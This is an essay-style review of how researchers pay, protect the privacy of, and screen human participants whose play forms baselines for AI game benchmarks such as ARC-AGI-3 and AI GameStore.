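The NeurIPS Code of Ethics (NeurIPS, 2023) requires researchers who use crowdsourcing to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out", which means the player's location. The NeurIPS paper checklist cites the code but uses the researcher's location instead. Its guide tells authors to pay at least the minimum wage "in your country", and the version that Ying and colleagues filled in, which also cites the code, refers to the country of the data collector.

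The difference matters when researchers and players are in different countries. Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) gives the US federal minimum wage as $7.25 an hour, a rate that dates from 2009. The British minimum for adults passed £12 an hour in 2025. An American team that paid British players $8 an hour would satisfy the checklist but break the code. If the same team recruited in a country with very low wages, the checklist would be the stricter rule. A team can satisfy both by paying the higher of the two minimums.

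Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12. It raised the minimum from £5 or $6.50 in April 2022 (Haycraft Mee, 2022) and has not changed it since. Even the recommended £9 is well below the British minimum wage, so a researcher can follow Prolific's advice and still break the NeurIPS code. Researchers often pay more than the platform requires. Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement* puts average pay in 2023 at just over £12 or $15 an hour.

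Some institutions set a higher minimum. The Scottish Government's *Research*, a guide to paying participants, requires at least the Real Living Wage, a voluntary British rate based on the cost of living. It also warns researchers not to treat that rate as a starting point.

These rules exist partly because pay on the early platforms was so low. Across 3.8 million recorded MTurk tasks, workers earned an average of $3.13 an hour, and only 4.2% of them earned more than the federal minimum wage. *Whose Ground Truth? (2021)* found no US regulation of pay for crowdwork. Those figures are now out of date, and past underpayment does not justify a low rate today.

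### What studies paid

Studies report pay in different ways, so comparing them requires conversion. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, or $77 to $93 an hour. The ARC Prize Foundation gives a typical figure of about $130, or $87 an hour. Participants earned another $5 for each game they solved.

The Foundation doesn't report average bonuses, but its data allow a rough estimate. Players solved the 25 public games in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. At that rate, someone who played six to nine games would have solved between two and four and earned about $13 to $19 in bonuses. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the true average may have been lower.

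MANBench paid participants $2 for an estimated 20 minutes and called this fair. That rate, $6 an hour, is below both Prolific's minimum and the US federal minimum wage, but the participants were in China, where it was well above the legal hourly minimum in any mainland city. The claim of fairness is reasonable by the NeurIPS standard if the 20-minute estimate was accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) paid 424 Prolific participants £15 an hour. The participants, whom Prolific had already screened for AI-related work, answered questions instead of playing games. They took 53.48 minutes on average, which implies average pay of about £13.37 each.

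| Study | Reported pay | Hourly rate without bonus | Hourly rate with average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games | $115–140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 per solved game | $77–93 | About $95–100 (estimated, using the $130 fee) |
| Bargaining game | $4 for 30 minutes, plus trading gains | $8 | About $24.50 |
| MANBench questions | $2 for an estimated 20 minutes | $6 | None reported |
| Human-AI complementarity questions | £15 an hour | £15 | None reported |

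ARC-AGI-3's pay was much higher than the others', but its participants had to travel to a testing centre. If the round trip took an hour, the $130 covered two and a half hours, or $52 an hour, which is still far above San Francisco's minimum wage, which passed $19 in July 2025.

AI GameStore can't go in the table because its paper gives no pay rate. Ying and colleagues answered "yes" to the NeurIPS checklist question covering pay, but their answer only points readers to their public repository. NeurIPS allows pay details in supplementary material, though it encourages authors to put them in the main paper. Prolific's minimum implies that players were paid at least about $2.67 for the 20 minutes of play, plus something for reading the instructions.

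### Time that nobody pays for

An advertised hourly rate depends on the researcher's guess about how long the study will take, because Prolific pays everyone the same fixed fee, however long they need. Suppose a researcher offers $6 for a study they expect to take 30 minutes, which is $12 an hour. If the typical player needs 45 minutes, that player earns $8 an hour, and one who needs 60 minutes earns $6 an hour.

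Prolific calculates the effective pay rate from the median completion time, not the researcher's estimate. The median is a sensible choice because a few people who leave the game open over lunch would raise the mean without having worked longer. If the effective rate falls below the minimum, Prolific flags the study and asks the researcher to add money. But half the players take at least the median time, so a study can pass this check while nearly half of them earn less than the minimum rate.

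The best protection against underpayment is a realistic estimate of how long the study takes. The Earlham College IRB (2021) tells researchers to have several students who aren't running the study complete it first, reading every page carefully. Estimating the time is easy for AI GameStore, where ten sessions of 120 seconds always take 20 minutes, but much harder for open-ended puzzles. In AutumnBench, players choose how long to explore each world before the test, so under a fixed fee, those who explore thoroughly earn less per hour than those who explore briefly. A fee based on an estimate that is too short could therefore underpay the most careful players and lower the human baseline.

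Prolific requires researchers to pay people they screen out, but the minimum is only £0.10 or $0.14, which covers about one minute at the platform's minimum hourly rate. A colour-vision test may take no longer than that, but a questionnaire about gaming habits probably will.

Participants who leave early or exceed the time limit get nothing by default. If someone's browser crashes in the ninth of ten games, the researcher can pay them only by sending a bonus. Dividing a very long study into sessions helps, because under Prolific's rules each session is a separate submission that must meet the minimum rate on its own. If Xie and colleagues had divided their 10 to 12 hours of games this way, a participant who quit after eight hours would have kept the pay for every completed and approved session.

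Rejected work is the most serious loss, since the participant has finished and still earns nothing. *Responsible Research with Crowds* describes how MTurk let clients refuse payment for any reason. Prolific allows it only on listed grounds, such as failed attention checks, implausibly fast completion or failed checks for AI use, each with its own conditions. A low game score should never be a reason to refuse the fee, because the purpose of the study is to find out how well people play.

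### The ARC-AGI-3 bonus

The Foundation intended its $5 bonus to encourage people to finish games and stay engaged for the full 90 minutes. Most apparently did, except for a small group whose sessions the Foundation excluded because they abandoned hard games to try more of the easy ones.

The Foundation attributed this to participants misunderstanding the bonus, but doesn't explain what they misunderstood. Some may have thought the bonus was most of their pay, when it was about a tenth. But participants who understood the bonus also had a reason to skip games. Suppose a player has 24 minutes left. If they spend it all on a hard game that they have a 20% chance of solving, their expected bonus is $1. If they instead find three easy games and spend eight minutes on each, with a 60% chance of solving each one, their expected bonus is $9. Eight minutes is realistic, since the median successful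 attempt took 8.1. Because the bonus was the same for every game, it encouraged participants to skip hard games for easy ones, which the Foundation didn't want.

Excluding these sessions made sense because a player who leaves a game after two minutes provides almost no evidence about whether they could have solved it. Without the exclusion, that player would still count as a failure if they had made more than 30 moves. Enough such failures would make a hard game look unsolvable and could have led the Foundation to simplify games that were already fine.

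The Foundation doesn't report how many sessions it excluded or how it distinguished players who were skipping games from players who were trying but stuck. If it excluded some players who were stuck, the published solve rates are too high. The exclusions don't undermine its central claim, that at least two people solved every game, because removing players can't add solvers.

The bonus also didn't match the score. Participants earned $5 for solving a game in any number of moves, but the Foundation compares agents with people by counting moves, so players had no financial reason to think before trying things out. Some restarted levels anyway to finish more efficiently once they had found the solution, so money wasn't their only motive. Others presumably didn't bother, and a bonus for using fewer moves might well have produced a tougher baseline.

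A better scheme would fix the list of games and the time for each, as AI GameStore did, so that nobody gains by leaving early. The researchers could then base the bonus on one game drawn at random, as Qian and colleagues did with their two trading games. Players wouldn't know which game would count, so they would have a reason to try in every game. The bonus should also depend on what the baseline measures, which for ARC-AGI-3 means the number of moves as well as the solution.

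### Whether paying for results backfires

Some researchers object to relying on money at all. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, an argument also known by the title *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, say that AI researchers depend too heavily on pay to get good data from people. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Good human data reflect how people behave when they are genuinely engaged in something.
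2. External rewards can weaken people's own interest in a task.
3. As that interest fades, people look for the quickest way to get paid.
4. Platforms respond with more money and tighter controls, which weaken interest further.
5. Researchers should therefore design tasks that people want to do, and use money sparingly.

The main evidence for the second step is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. The children who had expected a reward drew slightly worse pictures during the experiment, and later spent much less of their free time drawing than the others. Psychologists call this loss of interest the overjustification effect. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who draws for a reward concludes that the reward was why they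 drew. Another is that a reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

The loss of interest after the reward stopped hardly matters for a baseline, though it is the more striking result, because researchers need a person to try hard for 20 or 90 minutes, not to play again next week. The slightly worse drawings are more relevant, but a small effect on four-year-olds is weak evidence about adults solving puzzles for money. The ARC-AGI-3 skippers fit the third step better because they looked for the quickest way to earn, but this doesn't show that they had enjoyed puzzles and that the bonus reduced their enjoyment.

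Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute a great deal without pay. Those contributors chose subjects they cared about. A game study that relied on the same motive would mostly attract people who love games, so its baseline would describe enthusiasts. Paying participants lets researchers also recruit people who are less interested in games.

Direct evidence from the platforms supports higher pay. Prolific cites a 2023 experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik on Prolific and MTurk, in which a higher rate reduced dropout and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. It also cites Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who found that the lowest rate people will accept is related to their attention span and demographics. A badly paid study therefore recruits a narrower group of people. Aksoy and Nevo suggest minimum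 rates of about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for studies of 30 minutes. These findings are plausible, although Prolific has an interest in publicising them because it earns a fee on top of participants' pay.

None of this shows that a bonus works better than adding the same money to the fixed fee. The evidence from Prolific is about the rate of pay, and Santy and colleagues object mostly to rewards that people come to work for. Both may be right, and a generous fixed fee with a small bonus may be the best arrangement for most game studies. A bonus is easier to defend in the bargaining game, where the chips have no value until the researchers promise to pay for them. A puzzle game already has a goal, so researchers should check in a pilot that adding money doesn't change what people try to do.

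### Whether high pay is undue inducement

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or to hide facts that would disqualify them from a study. Prolific notes that some universities set a maximum hourly rate to avoid "undue coercion". The phrase is a little misleading, because coercion involves a threat and nobody is worse off for receiving a generous offer.

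The *Paying research participants policy* of JUST, a UK research centre, sets £27.50 for a one-hour session and describes this as a thank-you, "not an incentive or inducement". But the amount can still influence people's decision to take part if they know it before they sign up. ARC-AGI-3's fee was more than twice as high per hour, so if a high rate alone made an offer improper, the Foundation's probably would be.

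Payment is an ethical problem only if it distorts a judgement about something that matters. People who would hesitate to take an experimental drug may talk themselves into it for $5,000. Someone who solves puzzles for 90 minutes risks boredom and a wasted afternoon, and $130 is a good reason to accept both. The Foundation's participants might have minded helping to test AI, but they didn't know that was the purpose, so the fee can't have persuaded them to overlook it.

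High pay can still damage the data. It gives people a reason to lie about being native English speakers or having normal colour vision, to sign up twice, or to get help with the game. These problems are worse online, where nobody can see the player. Researchers should address them with better checks on eligibility and identity, since cutting the fee would also drive away honest people. A large payment that depends on finishing is a more serious concern, because players who want to leave would lose the money. Researchers can solve that by paying players for the time they complete.

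### What a baseline costs

The following budgets show how these choices affect the total cost. The online study is modelled on AI GameStore, with 100 games and ten usable plays of each. Each person plays ten games, so the study needs 100 people. The games take 20 minutes, and consent and instructions take another ten minutes. The study recruits 115 people to allow for exclusions and pays them $12 an hour, plus an average bonus of $2. It also pays $0.14 each to 50 people who are screened out. Prolific adds a platform fee, assumed here to be one third of all payments to participants.

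The budget for the in-person study uses ARC-AGI-3's reported totals of 486 participants and 2,893 attempts. It assumes a $130 fee for each participant, a bonus for 42% of attempts, ten people per session, and $1,000 per session for the room and staff. The session size and the room and staff cost are guesses. Both budgets leave out tax, software and the researchers' own time.

| Cost | Online | In person |
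|---|---|---|
| Fixed fees | $690 | $63,180 |
| Bonuses | $230 | About $6,100 |
| Screened-out people | $7 | None |
| Platform fee | $309 | None |
| Room and staff | None | $49,000 |
| **Total** | **About $1,240** | **About $118,000** |

Much of the difference is due to scale, because the in-person study recorded 428 hours of play and the online study only 38. On these assumptions, an hour of play costs about $32 online and $276 in person, which is between eight and nine times as much.

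Running the models can cost as much as the human baseline. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Ying and colleagues report the median number each model used per game, from 108,285 for GPT-5.2 to 382,148 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, all seven models together would use about 141 million tokens to play the 100 games once. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $700, and three runs would cost about $2,100. Prices vary widely between models, and a more elaborate harness raises the cost. The human baseline costs more than any single model's run, but researchers pay for it once and can reuse it for every later model.

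The Foundation says testing one advanced model on the full ARC-AGI-3 evaluation set costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 a run, testing four models would cost about as much as the whole in-person study.

These figures make it hard to justify low pay by a lack of funds. Raising the online study's rate from Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour to the $16 that Aksoy and Nevo suggest for a half-hour study would add about $610, including the platform fee, which is less than the cost of running the seven models once.

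## Privacy of gameplay recordings

Researchers usually keep a record of how each participant played as well as the score, and they may publish that record. The risk to the participant depends mainly on who can get a copy and whether someone could link it to the participant's name.

### What a browser game can record

A game that runs in a browser can log every key press and click with its exact time, along with the path of the mouse between clicks. With the player's permission, it can also record the screen, webcam and microphone. The web server receives the player's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, even if the researchers don't want it. Prolific usually includes the player's Prolific ID in the web address that opens the study, so an ordinary server log may hold both the ID and the IP address.

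A baseline needs only some of this information:

| Item | What the baseline needs it for | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score or number of moves | This is the result | Very low |
| Order of key presses and clicks | Counting moves and checking scores | Low |
| Exact time of each input | Timed games, and checks for rushing or AI use | Moderate |
| Mouse path between clicks | Rarely anything | Moderate |
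| Video of the game area | Finding faults in the game | Usually low |
| Whole screen, webcam or audio | Nothing | High |
| IP address | Spotting repeat entries | High |
| Platform ID | Paying people and preventing repeat entries | High |
| Age, gender, gaming experience | Describing the sample | Depends on the size of the group |

A list of moves can sometimes replace the video. The engine behind *ARC-AGI-3* can reproduce a whole playthrough from its recorded actions, a feature developers use to test the games. AI GameStore's games use only the keyboard, so Ying and colleagues had no reason to store mouse paths.

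Players' words reveal more about them than their moves do. Xie and colleagues analyse players' actions, the reasons they give for their decisions, and the messages they send each other. Someone explaining a decision may mention a job or a home town, so researchers have to read such text before they release it.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

Data are anonymous if nobody could reasonably trace them to a person. Pseudonymised data use codes instead of names, but someone with additional information, such as a list matching codes to names, can still trace the data to a person.

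The distinction between coded and anonymous recordings matters most under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which the United Kingdom has largely kept. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so a team that holds both coded recordings and the list matching codes to names holds personal data. The team needs a legal basis for using the data, must tell participants the purpose, and may not collect more data or keep them longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Data are anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

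Whether a gameplay recording counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. This helps a team that shares recordings with one trusted laboratory more than a team that publishes them, because readers could include a participant's friend or employer, who might recognise the participant.

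The GDPR can apply to American researchers if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The Common Rule is narrower and treats data as identifiable only if the researcher can readily work out who someone is, so the same file may count as personal data in Europe and as unidentifiable in the United States.

### Platform IDs and small groups

A platform ID can connect a person's records across many studies, even if it looks anonymous. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease et al., 2013) showed that MTurk IDs could expose workers' personal information. In one demonstration, a web search for an ID produced the worker's photograph and full name. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* explains that Amazon used the same code for a person's MTurk account and their activity elsewhere on its site, such as product reviews. However, the blogger psadil reports in *Anonymizing MTurk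 WorkerIDs* that a search for their own ID found nothing, perhaps because the account was new.

Many researchers may have collected MTurk worker IDs without thinking about it. According to Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance*, MTurk automatically attached the ID to answers in surveys hosted on its own site. The marketplace has closed, but any old dataset that includes the IDs is still a privacy risk.

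Prolific members keep the same ID from one study to the next. If one team publishes game scores with these IDs and another publishes answers to a depression questionnaire, anyone can link a person's results across the two studies. Researchers can prevent this by replacing each ID with a random code. A common shortcut is to generate the code from the ID using a standard scrambling formula, called a hash, but anyone with a list of IDs can apply the same formula and look for matches.

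Demographic details can identify people even without an ID. Two of AI GameStore's 106 participants were non-binary. If a data file listed each participant's gender and exact age, anyone who knew that a particular non-binary person had taken part could probably find that person's scores. Ying and colleagues' paper reports gender and age only for the whole group, so it avoids this problem.

Aggregate data protects privacy less when the group is small. Jiang and colleagues had 15 volunteers for PlayerBench and give age group and gender only in aggregate, but they also chart each participant's successful and unsuccessful attempts. A friend who knew that a volunteer had played 67 tasks could find that person's success rate on the chart. The harm is trivial for a web game, but it could be more serious for a test of memory or reasoning.

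### Patterns of movement

Some recordings can identify a person without an ID or any demographic details. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which people slice flying blocks in time to music. Players had uploaded about 2.7 million recordings to a public scoreboard, where others could verify their scores. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement from each player, then tested it on other sessions, almost always from different days. With 100 seconds of movement, the model identified the correct player among all 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73.20% with 10 seconds of movement and about 48% with two.

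Picking one person out of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits of information, which is 15.8 bits for a group this size. The model's eight most important measurements, which mostly reflect height and arm length, together provide about 12 bits, enough to distinguish some 4,000 people. Most of the remaining information came from how people moved.

The model matches a new recording with earlier ones by the same player, so an observer can name the player only if they have another recording whose owner they already know. Nair and colleagues tested only one game, and caution that the result may not carry over to others.

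Key presses in a grid game carry far less information about the player than motion data from virtual reality. A VR headset and two hand controllers produce 18 measurements at least 60 times a second, or more than 1,000 numbers a second. ARC-AGI-3 offers at most seven kinds of action, and nothing changes until the player takes one. The human baseline averages about 685 actions per public game, and a typical successful attempt lasts about eight minutes, so players make roughly one or two moves a second. The puzzle also determines many of those moves, and unlike headset positions, they don't reveal the player's height.

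First-run play offers further protection. Players with five or fewer Beat Saber recordings were significantly harder to identify, while the model identified those with at least 100 more than 99.5% of the time. A baseline participant plays each game once, usually as a beginner, so an observer would have to match their style to their play in a different game.

Exact timing makes a gameplay recording easier to trace to a player, because people differ in how long they hold a key and how quickly they press the next one. AI GameStore's fast games probably reveal more about a player than ARC-AGI-3's turn-based puzzles do. If a recording lists moves without times, a platform ID carelessly left in the data is a much greater privacy risk than a distinctive style of play.

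### What three studies released

The 342 replays from the ARC Prize Foundation contain moves and results, which are hard to trace to anyone. The Foundation has not published replays of the 110 private games, mainly because those replays would reveal the solutions.

Ying and colleagues released human data for AI GameStore with coded participant IDs, which they correctly call pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The release accompanies the ten public games, and the other 90 are private. If it covers only those ten, the average participant appears in it about once, since each person played ten of the 100 games. The data have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell them if they give credit.

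PlayerBench has the most clearly described privacy arrangements. Jiang and colleagues told volunteers beforehand that they would record video of the game along with keyboard and mouse input. The video covered only the game area of the browser tab, without sound or webcam. Volunteers could enter a nickname instead of a name, and the researchers stored it separately from the recordings. Someone who obtained both files could still match them, but a leak of the recordings alone would not expose the names. The team has released its code, models and task descriptions, but is holding back other materials while it considers copyright.

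### Why withdrawal stops working

Before publication, a researcher can deal with a withdrawal by finding the participant's code, deleting the recording and recalculating the baseline. After publication, the researcher can delete only their own copy. The GDPR requires an organisation that has published personal data and must then erase them to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them. It can't inform people who downloaded the file without leaving a name. A CC BY licence is also irrevocable, so people who already have the data may keep using them. (The licence deals with the publisher's rights, and is no substitute for the participants' consent.)

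Deleting a gameplay recording won't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, and hardly any developer would do that to remove one person's recording of a puzzle game.

Protecting privacy can make withdrawal impossible. Once a team destroys its list of names and codes, it can no longer tell which recording belongs to a participant who wants to withdraw. Keeping the list avoids this problem but leaves the data pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The sensible compromise is to give participants a deadline for withdrawing, such as 30 days, after which the team destroys the list and publishes the recordings.

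### Replays as solutions and training data

Later use is harder to judge than privacy, because even a fully anonymous replay can be used for a purpose the player never considered. The Foundation's demonstration software scores 100% on all the public games by copying successful moves from human replays. This works without any understanding of the rules because the same moves produce the same results. The Foundation released the software to show that a high score on the public games is not evidence of general intelligence, and it keeps those scores off its official leaderboard.

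Perfect public scores are therefore difficult to interpret. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% on the public games, and ARC Prize does not normally verify such entries. These scores may well be genuine. In *Schema* (2026), an agent built on Claude Fable 5 beat the human baseline on all 25 games, using 57% as many actions overall. But readers need the code and the records of each run, not just the score, to tell whether an agent worked out the games, copied replays or used a model that had seen them in training.

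Developers can also train agents on human play. GameLab's *Human Data* page offers the decisions of people who play its games as material for AI. Jiang and colleagues describe human recordings as expensive to collect and list several projects that have used them, one with up to 1,600 hours of play. The 342 public replays amount to only about 50 hours, if they are of average length for the study. Training on them would do little to improve an agent's general ability, but it could greatly improve its performance on those 25 games.

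Consent to be measured probably does not cover training, although one can argue that it does because the recording is anonymous, the player has been paid, and a benchmark already helps developers improve their systems. But measuring someone's play produces a standard for comparison, whereas training on it teaches a system to imitate what that person did, so a player could agree to be measured and still object to training.

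Vague consent wording leaves it unclear whether volunteers agreed to their recordings being used to train AI. PlayerBench's volunteers were told that the recordings were "for research", and that research is about training game agents. Jiang and colleagues trained their agents only on play by AI systems, but they stored the human recordings in the same format. A volunteer could reasonably have read "research" as either including or excluding training on the recordings. ARC-AGI-3's participants heard nothing about AI during their sessions, so they can hardly have made an informed choice about whether their recordings could be used to train it, even if they signed a general release.

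### The scientific case for release

Other researchers can use published replays to check a baseline by recounting the moves, trying a different summary statistic or looking for faulty games. The Foundation found, for instance, that two of 11 players of one game never got past the second level, while most of the others finished the game. This suggests that the hard part was getting started. Other teams can also reuse the recordings instead of paying for a new study.

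*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) points out that the official ARC-AGI-3 replays don't include what players expected or planned. The project collected a dataset of people thinking aloud as they played. Such data are valuable for studying how people learn, but a voice is much easier to recognise than a list of key presses, so transcripts are safer to publish than audio.

Many later studies don't need individual recordings. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared agents with people using only published summary statistics, so it describes participants' consent as "not applicable". Researchers can publish the number of moves on each level and share more sensitive recordings on request. Nair and colleagues, for example, withheld their full dataset even though the recordings were already public, and offered qualified researchers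 a reduced version.

### Practical safeguards

Researchers can protect players' privacy most easily by collecting less data. For a turn-based game, they can usually record just the moves and total time, leave the webcam and microphone off, and ask for an age group instead of an exact age. They should also set the web server not to keep IP addresses, or delete the addresses after checking for repeat entries.

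Researchers should move platform IDs to a separate, restricted file as soon as the session ends, and use a random code to link each ID to its recording. The team needs this file to pay participants and handle withdrawals, but the people analysing the games don't need it. Before releasing the recordings, the team should check them for typed names and check whether any participant has a unique combination of age, gender and country.

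Each kind of data needs its own deletion date, which participants should see before they agree to take part. A team might delete IP addresses after a week, and the file of platform IDs once participants have been paid and the withdrawal deadline has passed. It might keep the coded moves for as long as others may need to check the baseline.

Researchers should ask for permission to publish recordings separately from consent to take part, and should ask separately again about using the recordings to train AI systems. Refusing either shouldn't affect a player's pay. If players can refuse training, the recordings need a licence or access agreement that upholds that choice, because CC BY allows training. *Open Play* shows that researchers can get explicit permission and still release a large dataset. It covers 1.5 million hours of ordinary video-game play by about 2,000 people, and its plan had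 players choose which gaming services to include and agree to donate the data. In a baseline study, some players will refuse publication, so the public replays may not represent the whole sample. Researchers can still count the scores of players who refuse, because publishing a median doesn't require publishing every replay.

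## Effort, attention and the exclusion of participants

A player can score zero on one of AutumnBench's planning problems, which ask people to steer part of a grid into a target pattern, through inability, misunderstanding or lack of effort. The player may have explored the world properly and still failed to work out its rules. They may have spoiled their only attempt because they did not realise that the reset button stops working during the test. Or they may have clicked at random to finish a paid session.

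A baseline should include failures caused by inability, because they show how hard the game is, while failures caused by lack of effort mostly show how people treat the study. Whether misunderstanding should count depends on what the game tests. In ARC-AGI-3, working out the goal is part of the task, so failures by players who never grasp it should count. AutumnBench explains its tests in a tutorial, so someone who misreads the tutorial fails for a reason that has little to do with learning how the game's world works.

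Low effort doesn't always lead to a low score. Warrier and colleagues wrote a program that presses keys and clicks cells at random. Within 1,000 steps, which take a human player about two to six minutes, it reached the target in 40% of attempts at the planning problems, and it always succeeded on nine of the 43 problems. A careless person could be just as lucky, so researchers who look for carelessness only among low scorers will miss some of it.

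### What each check detects and misses

Researchers apply an approval-rate filter before anyone plays, so it can't depend on game scores, but *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* found that approval ratings did not predict data quality. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, suggest that careless participants can keep a good record because universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes.

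Attention checks are better at finding people who don't read, but how well they work depends heavily on the question. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave five checks to more than 2,600 people in the United States. Of the MTurk participants, 98% could multiply three by four, but only 76% could name a colour mentioned in the consent form. At least 98% of Prolific participants passed each check, yet about one in six of them could not later say which of three short videos they had watched in the survey.

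*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found that easy attention checks hid most of the difference between MTurk and Prolific participants. MTurk participants passed an average of 2.3 out of three ordinary checks, and Prolific participants passed 2.8. The gap was much wider on an infrequency scale, a set of statements that attentive people rarely endorse. Scores on the scale run from 0 to 44, and lower is better. MTurk participants averaged 20.8 and Prolific participants 2.1.

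None of these checks measures effort at a game. A participant can read every instruction, pass every check and then press keys at random until the time runs out.

A comprehension check can detect misunderstanding, as long as it tests only what the instructions explain. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) recruited people to play simple two-player number games and asked each to calculate the points for a made-up outcome. This tests arithmetic as well as understanding of the rules. Excluding everyone who got it wrong would remove some people who understood the game but are bad at arithmetic, and who might also play worse. Manning and Horton don't list a failed comprehension check among their grounds for exclusion. Another option is to let people reread the instructions and try again, since the aim is for everyone to understand the game before they start.

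Practice rounds prevent misunderstanding rather than detect it. In a study of first-run play, they have to use a different game, or they will give away part of the solution. ARC-AGI-3 instead makes the first level of each game easy enough to serve as a tutorial. A player who makes no progress on that level may be confused about the controls or may not be trying, and the score doesn't show which.

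A minimum completion time can identify participants who rush. Douglas and colleagues had an assistant complete their survey as fast as possible while still reading every question. This took three minutes, and about 10% of Prolific participants were faster. A minimum time misses people who leave the survey open while watching television, and it suits surveys better than games because a skilled player may also finish quickly. For a game, researchers could time a colleague who already knows the solution and treat anything faster as suspicious. A minimum number of actions can identify idle players, but a player can easily exceed it by pressing one key repeatedly.

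Replays provide the most detailed evidence because they show what a player tried. AutumnBench players often reset a world and then repeated much the same moves, which looks like deliberate experimentation. But replays can mislead. AutumnBench's worlds keep running when a player does nothing, and the software treats each idle step as a choice to wait, so a player who is watching closely can leave the same record as one who has walked away. Reviewers may also see laziness in a replay because they know it ended in failure. They should use a written standard and judge the play without seeing the result.

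### Data quality across platforms

Douglas and colleagues classed participants as high quality only if they passed at least four of the five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and gave a sensible answer to an open question or left it blank. Participants also needed a unique account, internet address and location, and must not have ticked a box at the end to say that their own data were poor. On Prolific, 67.9% qualified, compared with 62.0% on CloudResearch's filtered version of MTurk, 53.2% on panels run by the survey company Qualtrics, and 52.8% among psychology students taking part for course credit. Only 26.4% qualified on ordinary MTurk, although the researchers had admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%.

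The 14% of Prolific members who ticked the box to say that their data were poor may be a better indication of how many made no effort than the overall figure of a third, because ticking it had no effect on their pay. The larger figure includes the 10% or so who failed the location test, which could just mean that they lived near another participant.

More recently, OConnel et al. (2025) classed 43.3% of Prolific participants and 9.9% of MTurk participants as high quality. Prolific again ranked above MTurk, but the lower figures don't show that either platform got worse, because the studies used different criteria. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and laboratory participants, and also found high quality on some platforms but not others. Laboratories lose some data too. In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing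 in Cognitive Research*, 87.6% of students tested in a laboratory met every quality criterion on a memory task.

Cohen and colleagues' study is the most relevant to game baselines because it measured performance. In 2021 they tested the vocabulary, processing speed, memory and sustained attention of 1,758 people from six platforms, all of whom had passed simple attention checks. People from market-research panels did worse on all four tests than people from crowdsourcing platforms, after adjustment for age and education. Prolific participants matched a large group of unpaid volunteers on processing speed but did worse on the other three tests. The volunteers may have been more able, or may have tried harder because they took the tests out of interest. Either way, the choice of platform can change a baseline even if everyone passes the checks.

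Choosing the platform with the most careful participants can also make the sample less representative. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues, which generally found that Prolific and CloudResearch had better data but less representative samples than the panel service Lucid. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that quality is the researcher's responsibility rather than the platform's. This is a fair point about study design, but the large differences between platforms in the same survey show that recruitment matters too.

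### Exclusion rules in real studies

Warrier and colleagues don't report how many people they screened out for colour-blindness or for failing attention or comprehension checks. The 517 participants are apparently those left after screening, since five problems each would give 2,585 attempts, almost exactly the 2,580 needed for 20 attempts at every problem. They also don't explain how they tested colour vision. If they only asked participants about it, some may have lied to get into the study.

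The remaining participants' scores still varied widely. Warrier and colleagues say that such differences often reflect effort rather than ability, so they use a score near the top of the range as the human baseline. They cite earlier research on online participants, including Douglas and colleagues' study, but did not measure effort themselves. The earlier research shows that some online participants are careless, but it does not establish that carelessness explains these scores.

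Much of the variation may have come from the scoring. Two of the three types of problem award either 0 or 1, so scores would differ a lot even if everyone tried equally hard. If each of 20 people has a 60% chance of solving a problem, about 12 will score 1 and eight will score 0. The researchers could have tested their explanation by checking the logs for careless participants, who should have explored very little in all five of their problems and done badly in most of them.

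*ARC-AGI-3* counts an attempt only if it has more than 30 actions. This rule raises the solve rate because almost all the attempts it excludes are failures. Each game has at least six levels, and hardly anyone could finish a game in 30 actions. Many of the attempts that counted were still short. Half of the counted failures lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone prompted them to stop. Some of these players had probably given up too soon, while others may have been stuck.

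The rule that an attempt must also last less than 30 minutes is stranger, because the ARC Prize Foundation stopped every player at 30 minutes. Taken literally, the rule excludes players who were still trying when time ran out, and they were probably among the most persistent. The Foundation doesn't explain how it treated their attempts.

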